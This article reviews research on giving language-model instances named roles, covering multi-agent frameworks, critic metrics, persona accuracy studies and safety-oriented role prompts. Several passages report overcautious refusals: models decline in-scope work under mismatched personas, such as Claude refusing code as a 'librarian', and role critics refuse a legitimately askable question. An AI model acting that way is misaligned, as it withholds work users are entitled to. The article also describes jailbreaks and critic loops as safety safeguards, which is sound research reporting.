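# Does giving AI model instances named roles make them more reliable?

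## What a role assignment contains and how its effect is measured

A role assignment is text that tells a language model what part to play, such as critic, Python programmer, safety monitor or chief executive. Language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT models and Google's Gemini, are programs that read text and produce a continuation of it. The makers of these three have also trained them to hold conversations, follow instructions and operate software. Developers now commonly run several copies of a model on one job and give each a different role, often so that some copies can check the work of others. The practice is based on the assumption that the roles make the result more reliable.

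A model instance is a running copy of a model with its own conversation and instructions. Two instances of the same model share their trained parameters, so any difference in behaviour comes from the text they are given, the tools they can use, or chance (models usually pick each next word partly at random). Much of that text is in the system prompt, the instructions that the developer places before the conversation. A persona prompt is text that gives the model an identity, ranging from a role label ("You are a critic") to a page of invented biography. A multi-agent system consists of several instances that exchange messages or pass work to one another.

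A small role assignment needs only two model instances. The executor, which produces the work, might have this system prompt: "You are a programmer. Write a Python function that does what the user asks, and return only the code." The critic could have this one: "You are a code critic. Read the request and the function. List every fault, then write ACCEPT or REJECT." If that verdict decides whether the function goes into the product, the critic is also a verifier. The role label takes up only a few words of each prompt, and if a developer deleted "You are a code critic," the second instance would still list faults.

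### Job titles from human organisations

The popularity of giving model instances job titles dates largely from 2023, when research groups released five frameworks for building such systems. The 2026 textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, still teaches the subject through all five.

In *CAMEL* (2023), Li, Hammoud and colleagues tried to replace the human who guides a chatbot from one step to the next. They reasoned that someone who knows nothing about trading cannot write good prompts for a trading program but can name two kinds of people who might build one. So one instance of GPT-3.5-turbo played a stock trader and gave instructions, and another played a Python programmer and carried them out. In early conversations, the instances sometimes swapped roles, repeated instructions back, promised work without doing it, or thanked each other endlessly.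 To prevent this, Li and colleagues added rules to the prompts, such as "Never flip roles!", a fixed format for answers, and a code word to end the conversation.

Two other frameworks were modelled on a software company. *MetaGPT* (Hong, Zhuge and colleagues, 2023) is based on the written procedures that human firms use to divide up work. Its product manager writes a requirements document, the architect turns it into a design, the project manager hands out tasks, the engineer writes code and a quality engineer tests it. The instances pass documents to each other instead of chatting, because Hong and colleagues thought idle chatter caused errors. *ChatDev* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead has a chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer, reviewer and tester work through design, coding and testing in a chain of two-party conversations.

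In *AutoGen*, Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023) built a general toolkit and argued that different configurations can bring out and combine one model's many abilities. In one of their applications, a Commander sends a question to a Writer, gets code back, and asks a Safeguard whether the code is safe to run. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023) modelled *ChatEval* on panels of human annotators. Careful studies of text quality use several judges because one judge may be biased or erratic, so ChatEval has several instances with different personas discuss which of two texts is better.

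All five rely heavily on an analogy with people. A human architect and a human engineer differ in education and experience, and their titles are a fair guide to both, whereas two instances of GPT-3.5 have had the same training. A title can still affect which part of that shared knowledge the model uses, but this is a weaker mechanism than hiring someone with different expertise, and it needs separate evidence.

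### The five parts of a role

What developers call a role usually has five parts. The first is a label, which is just a name or title. The second is a task instruction, such as "list every fault". The third is the information the instance sees. In MetaGPT, each instance subscribes to the messages relevant to its job, so the architect reads the requirements and can ignore the test reports. A role often includes permissions as well. MetaGPT's product manager can search the web, for example, and its engineer can run code. Limits enforced by the software differ from limits that exist only in the prompt. The fifth part is the model that fills the role, which can differ from one role to another.

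An experiment that changes several parts of a role assignment at once can't show which of them mattered. Hong and colleagues started with an engineer alone, then added the other job titles. On a scale from 1 (does not work) to 4 (flawless), the software's score rose from 1.0 with the engineer alone to 4.0 with four roles. Manual corrections fell from 10 to 2.5, and the cost rose from $0.92 to $1.39. But each added title came with a new instance, a new task and new material for the engineer to read, so untitled instances with the same tasks might have done as well.

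Qian and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the role by keeping ChatDev's workflow and deleting the roles from every system prompt. Their quality score, which multiplies three measures between 0 and 1, dropped from 0.3953 to 0.2212, more than when they removed any other part. Most of the drop came from a fall in the share of programs that ran, from 88% to 58%. However, the deleted text included phrases such as "careful reviewer for bug detection" and "prefer GUI design", so the deletion removed some task instructions along with the role names.

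Chan and colleagues used a cleaner control in ChatEval. They ran two instances of ChatGPT for two turns each, once with different personas and once with the same line describing each as "an Annotator". The pair agreed with the human majority on 60% of questions with different personas and 53.8% with identical ones, which was also the score of a single instance. The number of instances and turns stayed fixed, so extra discussion cannot explain the gap. However, the test had only 80 questions, so the gap amounts to five questions. The personas were also descriptions meant to give each instance its own perspective on the text, so the test still varied the label and the instructions together.

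Researchers can easily change only a role's label, so that any difference in results between labels can be attributed to the label itself. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) used ChatEval's code, kept every instruction the same, and replaced the name "General Public" with titles such as "Judge" or "Expert".

Few studies have measured the effect of a persona carefully. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance. The personas ranged from medical doctors and software developers to a devil's advocate and, for a problem about coin flips, a coin. Several papers did not test a model without a persona, and 15 of the 21 tested only OpenAI models. Many personas also mixed attributes that might matter, such as expertise, with ones that should not, such as a first name.

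Even varying one part at a time can miss effects that depend on how the parts combine. A label might matter only when the task instruction is vague, so a study that compares "critic" with "reviewer" under a detailed checklist may find no effect, while a developer with a one-line prompt may still see one. Testing every combination would address this, but five parts with two settings each give 32 combinations.

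### Paying for the extra instance

Adding a second instance also adds computation, and models tend to do better when they can write out more reasoning or make several attempts, regardless of their role names. Van Duijn and colleagues list the competing explanations for a multi-agent gain: the collaboration itself, the protocol that organises it, the prompt engineering in the role descriptions, or just the extra computation.

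Li and colleagues reported that human judges preferred CAMEL's solutions in 76.3% of votes and single answers from GPT-3.5-turbo in 10.4%. But each CAMEL solution came from a conversation of up to 40 messages, which GPT-4, a stronger model, condensed into a final solution. ChatDev's comparison with the single-agent program GPT-Engineer was also uneven, since ChatDev used about 23,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) per task and GPT-Engineer about 7,200. More tokens do not guarantee a better program. In the same test, which ChatDev's designers ran, MetaGPT used the most tokens but scored barely above GPT-Engineer. MetaGPT's designers ran their own evaluation on different tasks, and in it MetaGPT beat ChatDev comfortably.

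A fair test compares a system with roles to one without roles that uses the same amount of computation. The system without roles can be a single instance that thinks for longer, or one that answers the question several times and returns the most common answer, which is called self-consistency. *PACE* (2026) collects comparisons with matched budgets and finds small differences in both directions. Multi-agent systems scored an average of 4.2 percentage points lower than single agents on two sets of software tasks when both used the same number of iterations, though each comparison used only 20 tasks. At roughly equal computation, debate between instances beat self-consistency by 1.3 points, and mixture-of-agents, which merges several instances' drafts, beat it by 2.7.

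*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) gave single instances and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require chaining several facts. Across Qwen3, a distilled DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5, the single instance consistently matched or beat the teams. The paper's explanation is based on the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. Let X be the original problem, Y the message that one instance writes about it, and Z the answer of a second instance that sees only Y. Then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another, so the second instance cannot recover anything about the problem that the message left out. Splitting up work can therefore lose information, but the theorem does not address how well a model uses the information it has. A short message can be easier to work from than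 a long history, which is why MetaGPT filters what each instance reads.

Comparing a team with a baseline that uses the same amount of computation tests whether the team is a good use of that computation. A better way to test the roles is to compare the team with an otherwise identical one that has neutral prompts, as in ChatEval's control.

### Measures of reliability

Reliability has several parts here, and a new role can improve one while it harms another. Accuracy is the share of final answers that are correct. For an instance that reviews work, the basic quantities are these:

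- detection rate = faulty items rejected ÷ all faulty items
- false-alarm rate = correct items rejected ÷ all correct items
- false-accept rate = faulty items approved ÷ all faulty items = 1 − detection rate

A critic can raise its detection rate by objecting more often, without getting better at telling faulty work from correct work. The ability to tell them apart is called discrimination. A simple measure of it is Youden's index, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for medical tests. The index is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate. A perfect critic scores 1. A critic that rejects everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that decides by coin toss also scores 0 on average.

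Take an invented example, in which two reviewers each see 50 faulty and 50 correct answers.

| Invented figures | Neutral reviewer | Harsh critic |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers rejected | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Correct answers rejected | 5 of 50 | 15 of 50 |
| Detection rate | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| False-accept rate | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Youden's index | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| F1 score | 0.71 | 0.76 |

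The harsh critic catches ten more faults but also wrongly flags ten more good answers, so it objects more often without being any better at telling good answers from bad. In a study that reported only detection rates, this would have looked like an improvement.

The last row matters because many papers report F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of rejections that were correct. F1 is higher for the harsh critic, and even a critic that rejected all hundred answers would score 0.67. Wu and colleagues used F1 to compare their separate Safeguard with a single instance that both wrote and checked the code, on 100 tasks of which half were unsafe. The separate design raised F1 by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo. The separate Safeguard may have been better at telling unsafe code from safe code, or it may only have rejected more often.

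The harsh critic and the neutral reviewer score equally on Youden's index, but which is the better choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If only 10 answers in 100 are faulty, the harsh critic catches two more faults than the neutral reviewer (8 against 6) but rejects 18 more good answers (27 against 9). It is then the better choice only if a missed fault does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. That may well be true for a command that deletes a database, but probably not for a style check. A change in strictness alone can also shift the index somewhat, so small differences deserve little weight.

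An objection improves an answer only if the executor acts on it, a step called uptake. Uptake can fail even when the critic is right. When Qian and colleagues removed ChatDev's role text, the reviewer's comments became general and the programmer changed little in response. If the objection is a false alarm, the executor may spoil correct work by acting on it. Suppose the executor in the invented example repairs a share r of the faulty answers returned to it and spoils a share s of the correct ones. The neutral reviewer then adds a net 30r − 5s correct answers and the harsh critic adds 40r − 15s, so the harsh critic adds more only if r is larger than s.

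## Whether a persona makes a single model more accurate

The simplest test of a role gives a single instance questions with known answers, with and without a persona, and compares the number it gets right. The usual argument for expecting a gain is that a model learns from both good and bad writers, and text that follows the words "world-class physicist" presumably contains better physics than average.

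### Early positive results

Two papers from 2023 seemed to confirm that a persona makes a model more accurate. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu and colleagues had a language model describe the ideal expert for each question, then put that description before the question. GPT-4 rated the resulting answers above plain ones, according to *mimeo* (2026), a paper on giving models written accounts of how experts think. Kong and colleagues introduced role-play prompting in the other paper. According to *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), playing a role can lead a model to reason step by step without being told to, with accuracy gains of 10–60% on certain tasks.

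GPT-4's preference for the answers doesn't show that they were more accurate, since it may reflect their tone. The accuracy gains are stronger evidence that a persona helps. But if they came from step-by-step reasoning, a plain request to think step by step should give much the same benefit. Many newer models reason this way by default, so in that case a role would help them less.

### 162 roles against no role

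Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested short labels on a much larger scale in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. Their 162 roles include 112 occupations, such as lawyer and software engineer, and 50 other roles, mostly relationships such as mother, friend and boss. The 2,410 questions come from MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge. The nine models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and the largest has 72 billion. Zheng and colleagues assigned each role both to the model ("You are a lawyer") and to its audience ("You are talking to a lawyer").

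A raw average over all these runs could confuse good roles with good models, so they fitted a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form:

accuracy of model m with role r = b + e(r) + u(m) + random error

Here b is the average accuracy without a role, e(r) is the effect of the role, and u(m) is how far model m sits above or below the average. A role helps if e(r) is above zero by more than chance would explain, and none of the 162 roles met that standard. Most had no significant effect, and a few, such as "ecologist" for a Mistral model, lowered accuracy. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 were insensitive to every role. In the Llama 3 family, more roles lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter model than of the 8-billion one.

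Models were only about 0.4 percentage points more accurate with roles that matched the subject of the question than with roles that didn't. Telling a model whom it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model draws on the knowledge of the person it plays.

The best role may vary from question to question. Accuracy rose significantly when Zheng and colleagues picked the role for each question after seeing which ones had answered it correctly, but none of their methods could find the best role in advance. Most of these methods, including trained classifiers, did little better than picking a role at random, and for Qwen2.5 they did worse than random.

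The after-the-fact result is also weaker than it looks. Someone who guesses 162 times on a four-option question will almost certainly be right at least once. The answers under different roles are far from independent guesses, but any change of wording that flips some answers will make the best case look impressive, even if no role contains useful information.

### Experts, laypeople and toddlers

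Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have published advice recommending expert roles. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested that advice on six commercial models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used 198 questions from GPQA Diamond, a science test on which people with a PhD in the field score about 65%. Another 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, because its answers to hard questions can vary between runs.

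The prompts included experts in eight fields and three personas with little knowledge, such as "a 4-year-old toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese." On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona significantly improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models showed no significant gain from any expert, and there were nine significant losses.

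The exceptions were both Gemini models. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on MMLU-Pro with all five expert personas, by 8.9 percentage points with the engineering expert. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained nothing from expert personas but scored 9.8 points higher on GPQA Diamond with the persona of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". With dozens of comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, and the gain from the child persona may well be one of them. Five gains in the same model are less likely to be due to chance, but Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't repeat them.

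Low-knowledge personas hurt accuracy more. All three reduced o4-mini's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, and the toddler persona reduced accuracy in four of the six models, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. So personas can affect a model's answers: telling a model to play someone ignorant can make it miss questions it would otherwise get right, but calling it an expert doesn't supply information it lacks.

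A mismatched title can also stop a model from answering. When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. This matters for a team of instances with narrow job titles, because real work often falls slightly outside those titles.

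The study's standard system prompt already called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so the experiment measured only what an expert title adds to a general compliment. The title might have a different effect on a model with an empty system prompt.

### Names and favourite colours

An expert title also implies competence, so a model could reasonably treat it as an instruction to be careful or technical. A persona unrelated to the task is a clearer test of identity. Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested such personas by adding lines such as "Your name is Victor" or "Your favorite color is green". They proposed three requirements for a well-behaved model. Let A(p) be the model's accuracy on a task with persona p, and A(0) its accuracy with no persona.

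- Expertise advantage: an expert in the subject should do no harm, so A(expert) − A(0) should be zero or more.
- Robustness: irrelevant details should change nothing, so the lowest value of A(p) − A(0) across all the irrelevant personas should be zero.
- Fidelity: relevant details should matter in the expected order, for example with a graduate above a primary-school pupil. The measure is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is as expected and −1 if it is reversed.

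The study tested nine open-weight models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models with expert personas met the first requirement, that they do not perform significantly worse, in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. In most of those tasks, the persona made no significant difference. Gemma-2-27B did significantly worse as a highly specialised expert in 22% of tasks, twice as often as it did better.

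Irrelevant details, such as names or colours, did more harm than expert titles. These details had a significant effect in 14% of tasks for the least sensitive model and 59% for the most sensitive, and the effect was usually negative. The worst drops were almost 30 percentage points. Larger models were no more robust to these details than smaller ones.

The robustness measure exaggerates the problem somewhat, because it takes the worst of twelve names or six colours. Even if names had no effect, the lowest of twelve noisy scores would usually fall below the baseline. But Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used a regression to estimate the average effect of irrelevant personas, and that was significantly negative too. A name therefore seems able to lower accuracy without describing any job or skill. The reason is unknown. Any odd sentence in the prompt might have the same effect, since the study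 had no control such as "The sky is blue".

The same regression included expert personas that a separate model, Gemma-2-27B, generated for each question, such as an expert in Minoan civilization or in "properties of the ceiling function". The more specific personas produced significant gains in accuracy, while fixed titles such as "expert in math" did not. But a persona written for one question also hints at the question's topic, and the second example names the relevant piece of mathematics. The gain may therefore come from the hint and have little to do with the identity.

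Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models that irrelevant attributes should not affect their answers. This improved robustness in the two largest models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, but made things worse in smaller ones.

### Better style and better answers

The questions so far had answers that a program could check. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) compared such questions with open-ended writing. They wrote 12 personas, each in three lengths: about 150 tokens, about 75, and a label of about five, such as "You are a mathematician." They tested these on six small open-weight models.

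Hu and colleagues' main results, apparently for Qwen2.5-7B, were mixed. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the minimal label and 66.3% with the long description. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, long personas raised scores by 0.65 points out of 10 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering. Reasoning also improved, but coding fell by 0.65. A long "safety monitor" persona made the model refuse more harmful requests. They concluded that personas help with what models learn from instruction training, such as format and tone, but harm recall of facts learned earlier.

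MT-Bench scores need careful interpretation because a language model assigns them. Here, Qwen3-32B graded each answer on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and clarity together, so an answer could score higher without being more correct. One task was to write an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report. The email scored 7 without a persona and 9 with a writer persona. The second version had a subject line, a politer opening and a numbered list of points to comment on. It was probably a better email, but its higher score isn't evidence that the persona improved accuracy.

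Hu and colleagues found a clearer case while building a system that switches personas on only when they help. They first had each model grade its own answers one at a time. Mistral-7B rated its answers as a mathematician above its answers without a persona in 68 of 100 comparisons. Yet the outside judge's mathematics score was 2.95 points lower with that persona than with none. They attribute this to the persona's longer, step-by-step format, which Mistral-7B scored higher even when the mathematics was wrong.

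The split between style and facts is also less consistent than the headline result suggests. Mistral-7B scored lower with matched expert personas in all eight MT-Bench categories, including writing and role-play. Each category has only ten questions, and the error margins are often around half a point, so several of the reported changes could be due to chance.

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, scored separately the qualities that MT-Bench combines. GPT-4o mini answered 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 marked each answer out of five on each quality without being shown which prompt had produced it. A one-line expert label raised expert depth from 3.64 to 3.82 and lowered clarity from 4.90 to 4.72, while accuracy stayed at 4.05. The best-matched detailed role raised depth to 3.92 but lowered clarity to 4.55 and accuracy to 4.01.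 On average, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Answers were better with the detailed role when people wanted advice, for example about chest pain, and better without a role when they wanted an explanation, for example of how interest rates affect inflation.

Judges may disagree about whether a persona makes answers more correct. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to real requests in which users had assigned a role with answers to the same requests without the role. Four different models graded 200 pairs of answers. All four gave the persona answers higher marks for expert depth and completeness, though Claude Opus 4.8's marks for depth were barely higher. Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash also gave the persona answers slightly higher marks for correctness, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 gave them lower ones.

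The added depth may be useful to someone who wants a fuller report. But it could do harm in a system where one instance relies on another's answer, because an answer that sounds more expert without being more accurate is harder to doubt.

### Any persona or the right persona

If a persona works by bringing out expertise, the right expert should do better than an arbitrary persona. Hu and colleagues tested this by comparing matched experts with the average over all 12 personas, which include a critic, a storyteller and a "compliant assistant". The last two models in the table are reasoning-distilled, which means their developers trained them to imitate the long reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1.

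| Model | MT-Bench: no persona | MT-Bench: average persona | MT-Bench: matched expert | MMLU: no persona | MMLU: average persona | MMLU: matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.56 | 7.61 | 7.53 | 71.7% | 66.9% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8.74 | 7.36 | 7.16 | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.23 | 7.42 | 7.46 | 68.4% | 49.1% | 46.3% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 6.51 | 6.75 | 6.73 | 53.1% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
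| R1-Qwen-7B | 6.78 | 6.73 | 6.73 | 52.6% | 35.1% | 34.4% |

On MT-Bench, the matched expert persona always scores within 0.2 points of the average persona. Using a persona instead of none usually changes the score by more than that, either up or down. So most of the effect seems to come from having a persona at all rather than from its expertise.

In the reasoning-distilled models, every persona tended to raise scores for reasoning, coding and STEM, whatever its field. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured text at the start sets off the reasoning habits that these models learned in training. That is plausible, but they didn't run the natural test, which would have been a long text with no persona in it. These models also lost accuracy on MMLU, where the setup gave them no chance to reason before answering.

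Personas helped Llama-3.1-8B more and hurt it less when they were in the system prompt rather than the user's message. Placement made little difference for Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral, a larger Mistral model.

Results on a test of cultural knowledge followed a similar pattern. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), each of ten personas raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, by 8.1 to 12.8 points. "Professor" helped most, but even the least effective persona produced almost two thirds of that gain. The accuracy of the larger GPT-OSS 120B barely changed, and a model with Africa-specific training lost five to six points under every persona.

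### Do personas interfere with recall?

Hu and colleagues suggest that MMLU scores fall because a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode and takes resources away from recalling facts. Two of their results fit this explanation. Longer personas did more damage than short ones, and the MMLU losses were larger in models trained more heavily to obey system prompts.

Neither result establishes why accuracy fell. Longer personas add more text, and no neutral text of the same length was tested as a control. The models compared also differ in many ways besides their training on system prompts. Deleting Llama-3.1-8B's default system prompt without adding a persona lowered its MMLU score from 68.4% to 64.0%, so part of the loss seen with personas may come from moving away from a familiar prompt.

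The scoring method is a more basic reason for doubt. For each MMLU question, Hu and colleagues took whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next token, instead of having it write out an answer. This was meant to keep formatting from affecting the result. But a persona can make a model more likely to begin with a sentence, and then the probabilities of the four letters may be a worse measure of what it knows.

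Llama-3.1-8B's results suggest a scoring fault. With a matched persona, its score on social science fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, which is worse than guessing. That persona was the "helpful assistant", which Hu and colleagues also used for MMLU's miscellaneous subjects, where the model still scored 68.0%. One persona probably wouldn't erase the model's knowledge of social science and leave most of the rest intact, so a fault in the scoring is more likely. If there is one, it may also explain part of the smaller losses in other models.

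The way answers are scored can also make a role appear to improve accuracy. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combined expert roles with a request to think step by step, and reported gains of up to 44 percentage points. The largest was on five-option algebra problems, where Gemma 3 12B's accuracy rose from 23.2% with step-by-step reasoning alone to 67.3% with a role added. But 23.2% is close to the 20% that guessing would give, and the same model solved about 85% of school mathematics problems without a role. The scoring program took the first text that looked like an answer, so the role may mainly have led the model to state its choice in a form the program could read. On the same algebra problems, GPT-4.1 gained only about two points over its best score without a role. Phi-4's accuracy on a science quiz fell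 from 73.2% to 40.0%.

Ji and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly. If personas strengthen instruction-following in general, a model with a persona should follow other instructions better. They added simple rules to each request that a program could check, such as a word count, a ban on commas or a fixed closing phrase. With a persona, compliance with these rules fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in all eight models. GPT-5.4 went from 78% to 58%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 89% to 60%. Longer answers did not explain the drop.

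A loss of that size is surprising when the only change is a phrase like "as a data scientist", and the result needs replication. If it holds up, it contradicts the idea of a general instruction-following mode. A narrower version of the idea could still be true, in which the persona is one more instruction that competes with the others, including the request for a correct answer.

The fall on MMLU may not be general either. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, also gave models expert roles on MMLU and compared the probabilities of the options. With English prompts, scores stayed level or rose slightly in all six models. Qwen3-32B went from 84.1% to 85.6%, Llama3-8B from 61.1% to 61.8%, and Mistral-7B from 58.8% to 58.9%. The last two are closely related to models that lost accuracy in Hu and colleagues' tests. The two studies worded the roles and laid out the questions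 differently, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. When Zhuang and colleagues wrote the role prompt in Khmer, Llama3-8B dropped to 33.3%.

Zhuang and colleagues propose that a role helps only if the model understands the role and its field of knowledge. As evidence, they gave Qwen3-4B richer descriptions of the expert in subjects where a simple role had hurt its accuracy. The loss shrank from 7 points to none in college physics and from 9 points to 4 in anatomy. Longer descriptions helped in these subjects, whereas Hu and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU. But Zhuang and colleagues had chosen the subjects because the first results were bad, and unusually bad results tend to improve on a second try whatever one changes.

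Choosing between these explanations would take experiments on the models' internal workings. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) uses a suitable method, copying internal signals from a run with one persona into a run with another to see which parts of the network change the answer. But it covers only models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, and the explanations would have to hold for much larger ones.

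### A librarian asked to write code

Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models on which a controlled experiment has tested whether personas affect accuracy. They were their makers' flagships in mid-2026 but were no longer the latest by December. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave both models 12 programming tasks with automated tests. The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. Each persona was a short biography with no instructions about how to write code: Maya, a thorough engineer; Ron, an engineer who likes to keep things short; and Linnea, a research librarian. Each model did every task five times with each persona and five times without one.

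| Share of tests passed | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Maya, thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Ron, minimalist engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Linnea, research librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Neither engineer persona improved the code. The Ron persona made Opus's responses 30% shorter, but his biography mentions that his code is usually shorter than his teammates', which amounts to an instruction to write shorter code.

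Linnea was meant as a control, a persona of similar length that didn't mention engineering. In 55 of 60 responses as Linnea, Opus added a disclaimer such as "I'm a research librarian, not a software developer", and in 12 it declined to write any code. Those 12 responses scored zero, which accounts for roughly 18 of the 25 points that Opus lost. Gemini 2.5 Flash similarly declined questions outside its persona's field. GPT-5.5 wrote the code when given the same biography as Opus.

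Salomon and colleagues defined and counted the disclaimers only after noticing them, and they tested only one persona of this kind. They also used only 12 tasks, and the difference in correctness between the two models is no longer significant in a stricter analysis that allows for variation between tasks. Because both models passed more than 90% of the tests without any persona, an engineer persona could have raised their scores only slightly. Harder tasks would be needed to test whether one helps a current model with code that it usually gets wrong.

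## Guardian roles and the refusal of harmful requests

The best evidence that a role can change what a model does comes from safety research. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Users can often get past this training with a jailbreak, a prompt that disguises the request, for instance as part of a game. In two studies from 2026, most models refused harmful requests more often when given guardian roles.

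### Mothers, judges and scientists

Prompts meant to make a model safer usually list principles, such as a ban on harassment. In *Simple Role Assignment is Extraordinarily Effective for Safety Alignment*, Zhou, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that such lists are always incomplete and don't specify how a principle applies in a given situation. They suggest that a role such as "mother" or "judge" implies both the values and how to apply them. They offer a proof that roles work better than principles, but it assumes an ideal role that already leads the model to the right values and the right reading of every situation. An ideal list of principles would do just as well under an equally generous assumption.

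Zhou and colleagues tested 29 social roles and three ethical theories on Qwen3-8B, using SafeEdit, a set of harmful requests in nine categories. Each prompt told the model that it was privately also, for example, a mother, and would "not answer in any way against the values and professional conduct" of that role. The prompts differed only in the name, a change of one to three words.

| Name in the template | Safe responses |
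|---|---|
| No role prompt | 54.0% |
| Mother, father, principal, teacher, scientist | 78.5% |
| Engineering director | 78.0% |
| Parent | 76.5% |
| Judge | 74.5% |
| Legislator, arbitrator | 73.0% |
| Deontology | 65.5% |
| Virtue ethics | 63.0% |
| Consequentialism | 54.0% |

All 29 social roles scored between 73.0% and 78.5%. The percentages imply a test of 200 requests, so the best and worst roles were only 11 requests apart. Zhou and colleagues note that most of the top roles look after children and that the concrete "mother" beat the abstract "parent", but "scientist" did as well as "mother", and "parent" was only four requests behind. Most of the effect probably came from the instruction in all the prompts to respect the role's values and professional conduct.

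The name still made some difference, because the same instruction had no effect with "consequentialism". This theory judges actions by their results and rules out no kind of action in advance, so it may have given the model little reason to refuse. Telling a model that it is also a theory may confuse it, too. A useful control would have kept the instruction and left out the role, asking the model to respect good values and professional conduct in general. Without that control, the experiment can't show how much a role adds to the request.

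### Adding critics

The full method also uses roles for reviewing answers. It works as follows:

1. The generator, an instance with the roles in its system prompt, answers the request.
2. Each critic, an instance with one role in its system prompt, decides whether the answer meets that role's standards. It either accepts the answer or rejects it and explains what to improve.
3. If any critic rejects the answer, the generator uses the feedback to revise it.
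4. The critics review the new answer, and the process repeats until they all accept or the system reaches its limit, which was two rounds in the main tests.

The roles in these tests were "mother" and "principal". For comparison, Zhou and colleagues also tested a list of principles from ShieldGemma, a Google safety filter, both in the generator's prompt alone and with the same kind of critic loop. The table gives the share of unsafe outputs on WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks.

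| Model | No role or principles | Principles, no critics | Roles, no critics | Principles with critics | Roles with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.4% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 32.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.4% | 50.2% | 59.0% | 30.0% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.2% | 34.8% | 35.4% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.8% | 19.8% | 16.0% | 13.6% | 3.0% |

The paper's headline result is that DeepSeek-V3's unsafe outputs fell from 81.4% to 3.6%. Roles in the generator's prompt account for 22.4 percentage points of the fall, and the critics account for the other 55.4. Without critics, roles did worse than principles in two of five models, about the same in Qwen3-8B, slightly better in Qwen3-235B, and better in Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20.0% unsafe outputs against 27.0%.

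Roles had a much clearer advantage in the critics' prompts, where role critics left far fewer unsafe outputs than principle-based critics in all four models. The number of critics probably doesn't explain this, because adding a second role raised Qwen3-8B's average score on SafeEdit only from 83.7% to 85.8%.

The role critics may just have been stricter. A mother or a school principal might object to many things that no list of principles forbids. One test question, from the Salad-Bench benchmark, was how someone might discredit legitimate voices of dissent. The model listed tactics such as misinformation and censorship when it used principles, but refused when it used roles, citing respect, fairness and integrity. Zhou and colleagues present this as a success for roles, but a student or journalist might ask the same question to understand propaganda, and the tactics in the first answer are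 common knowledge.

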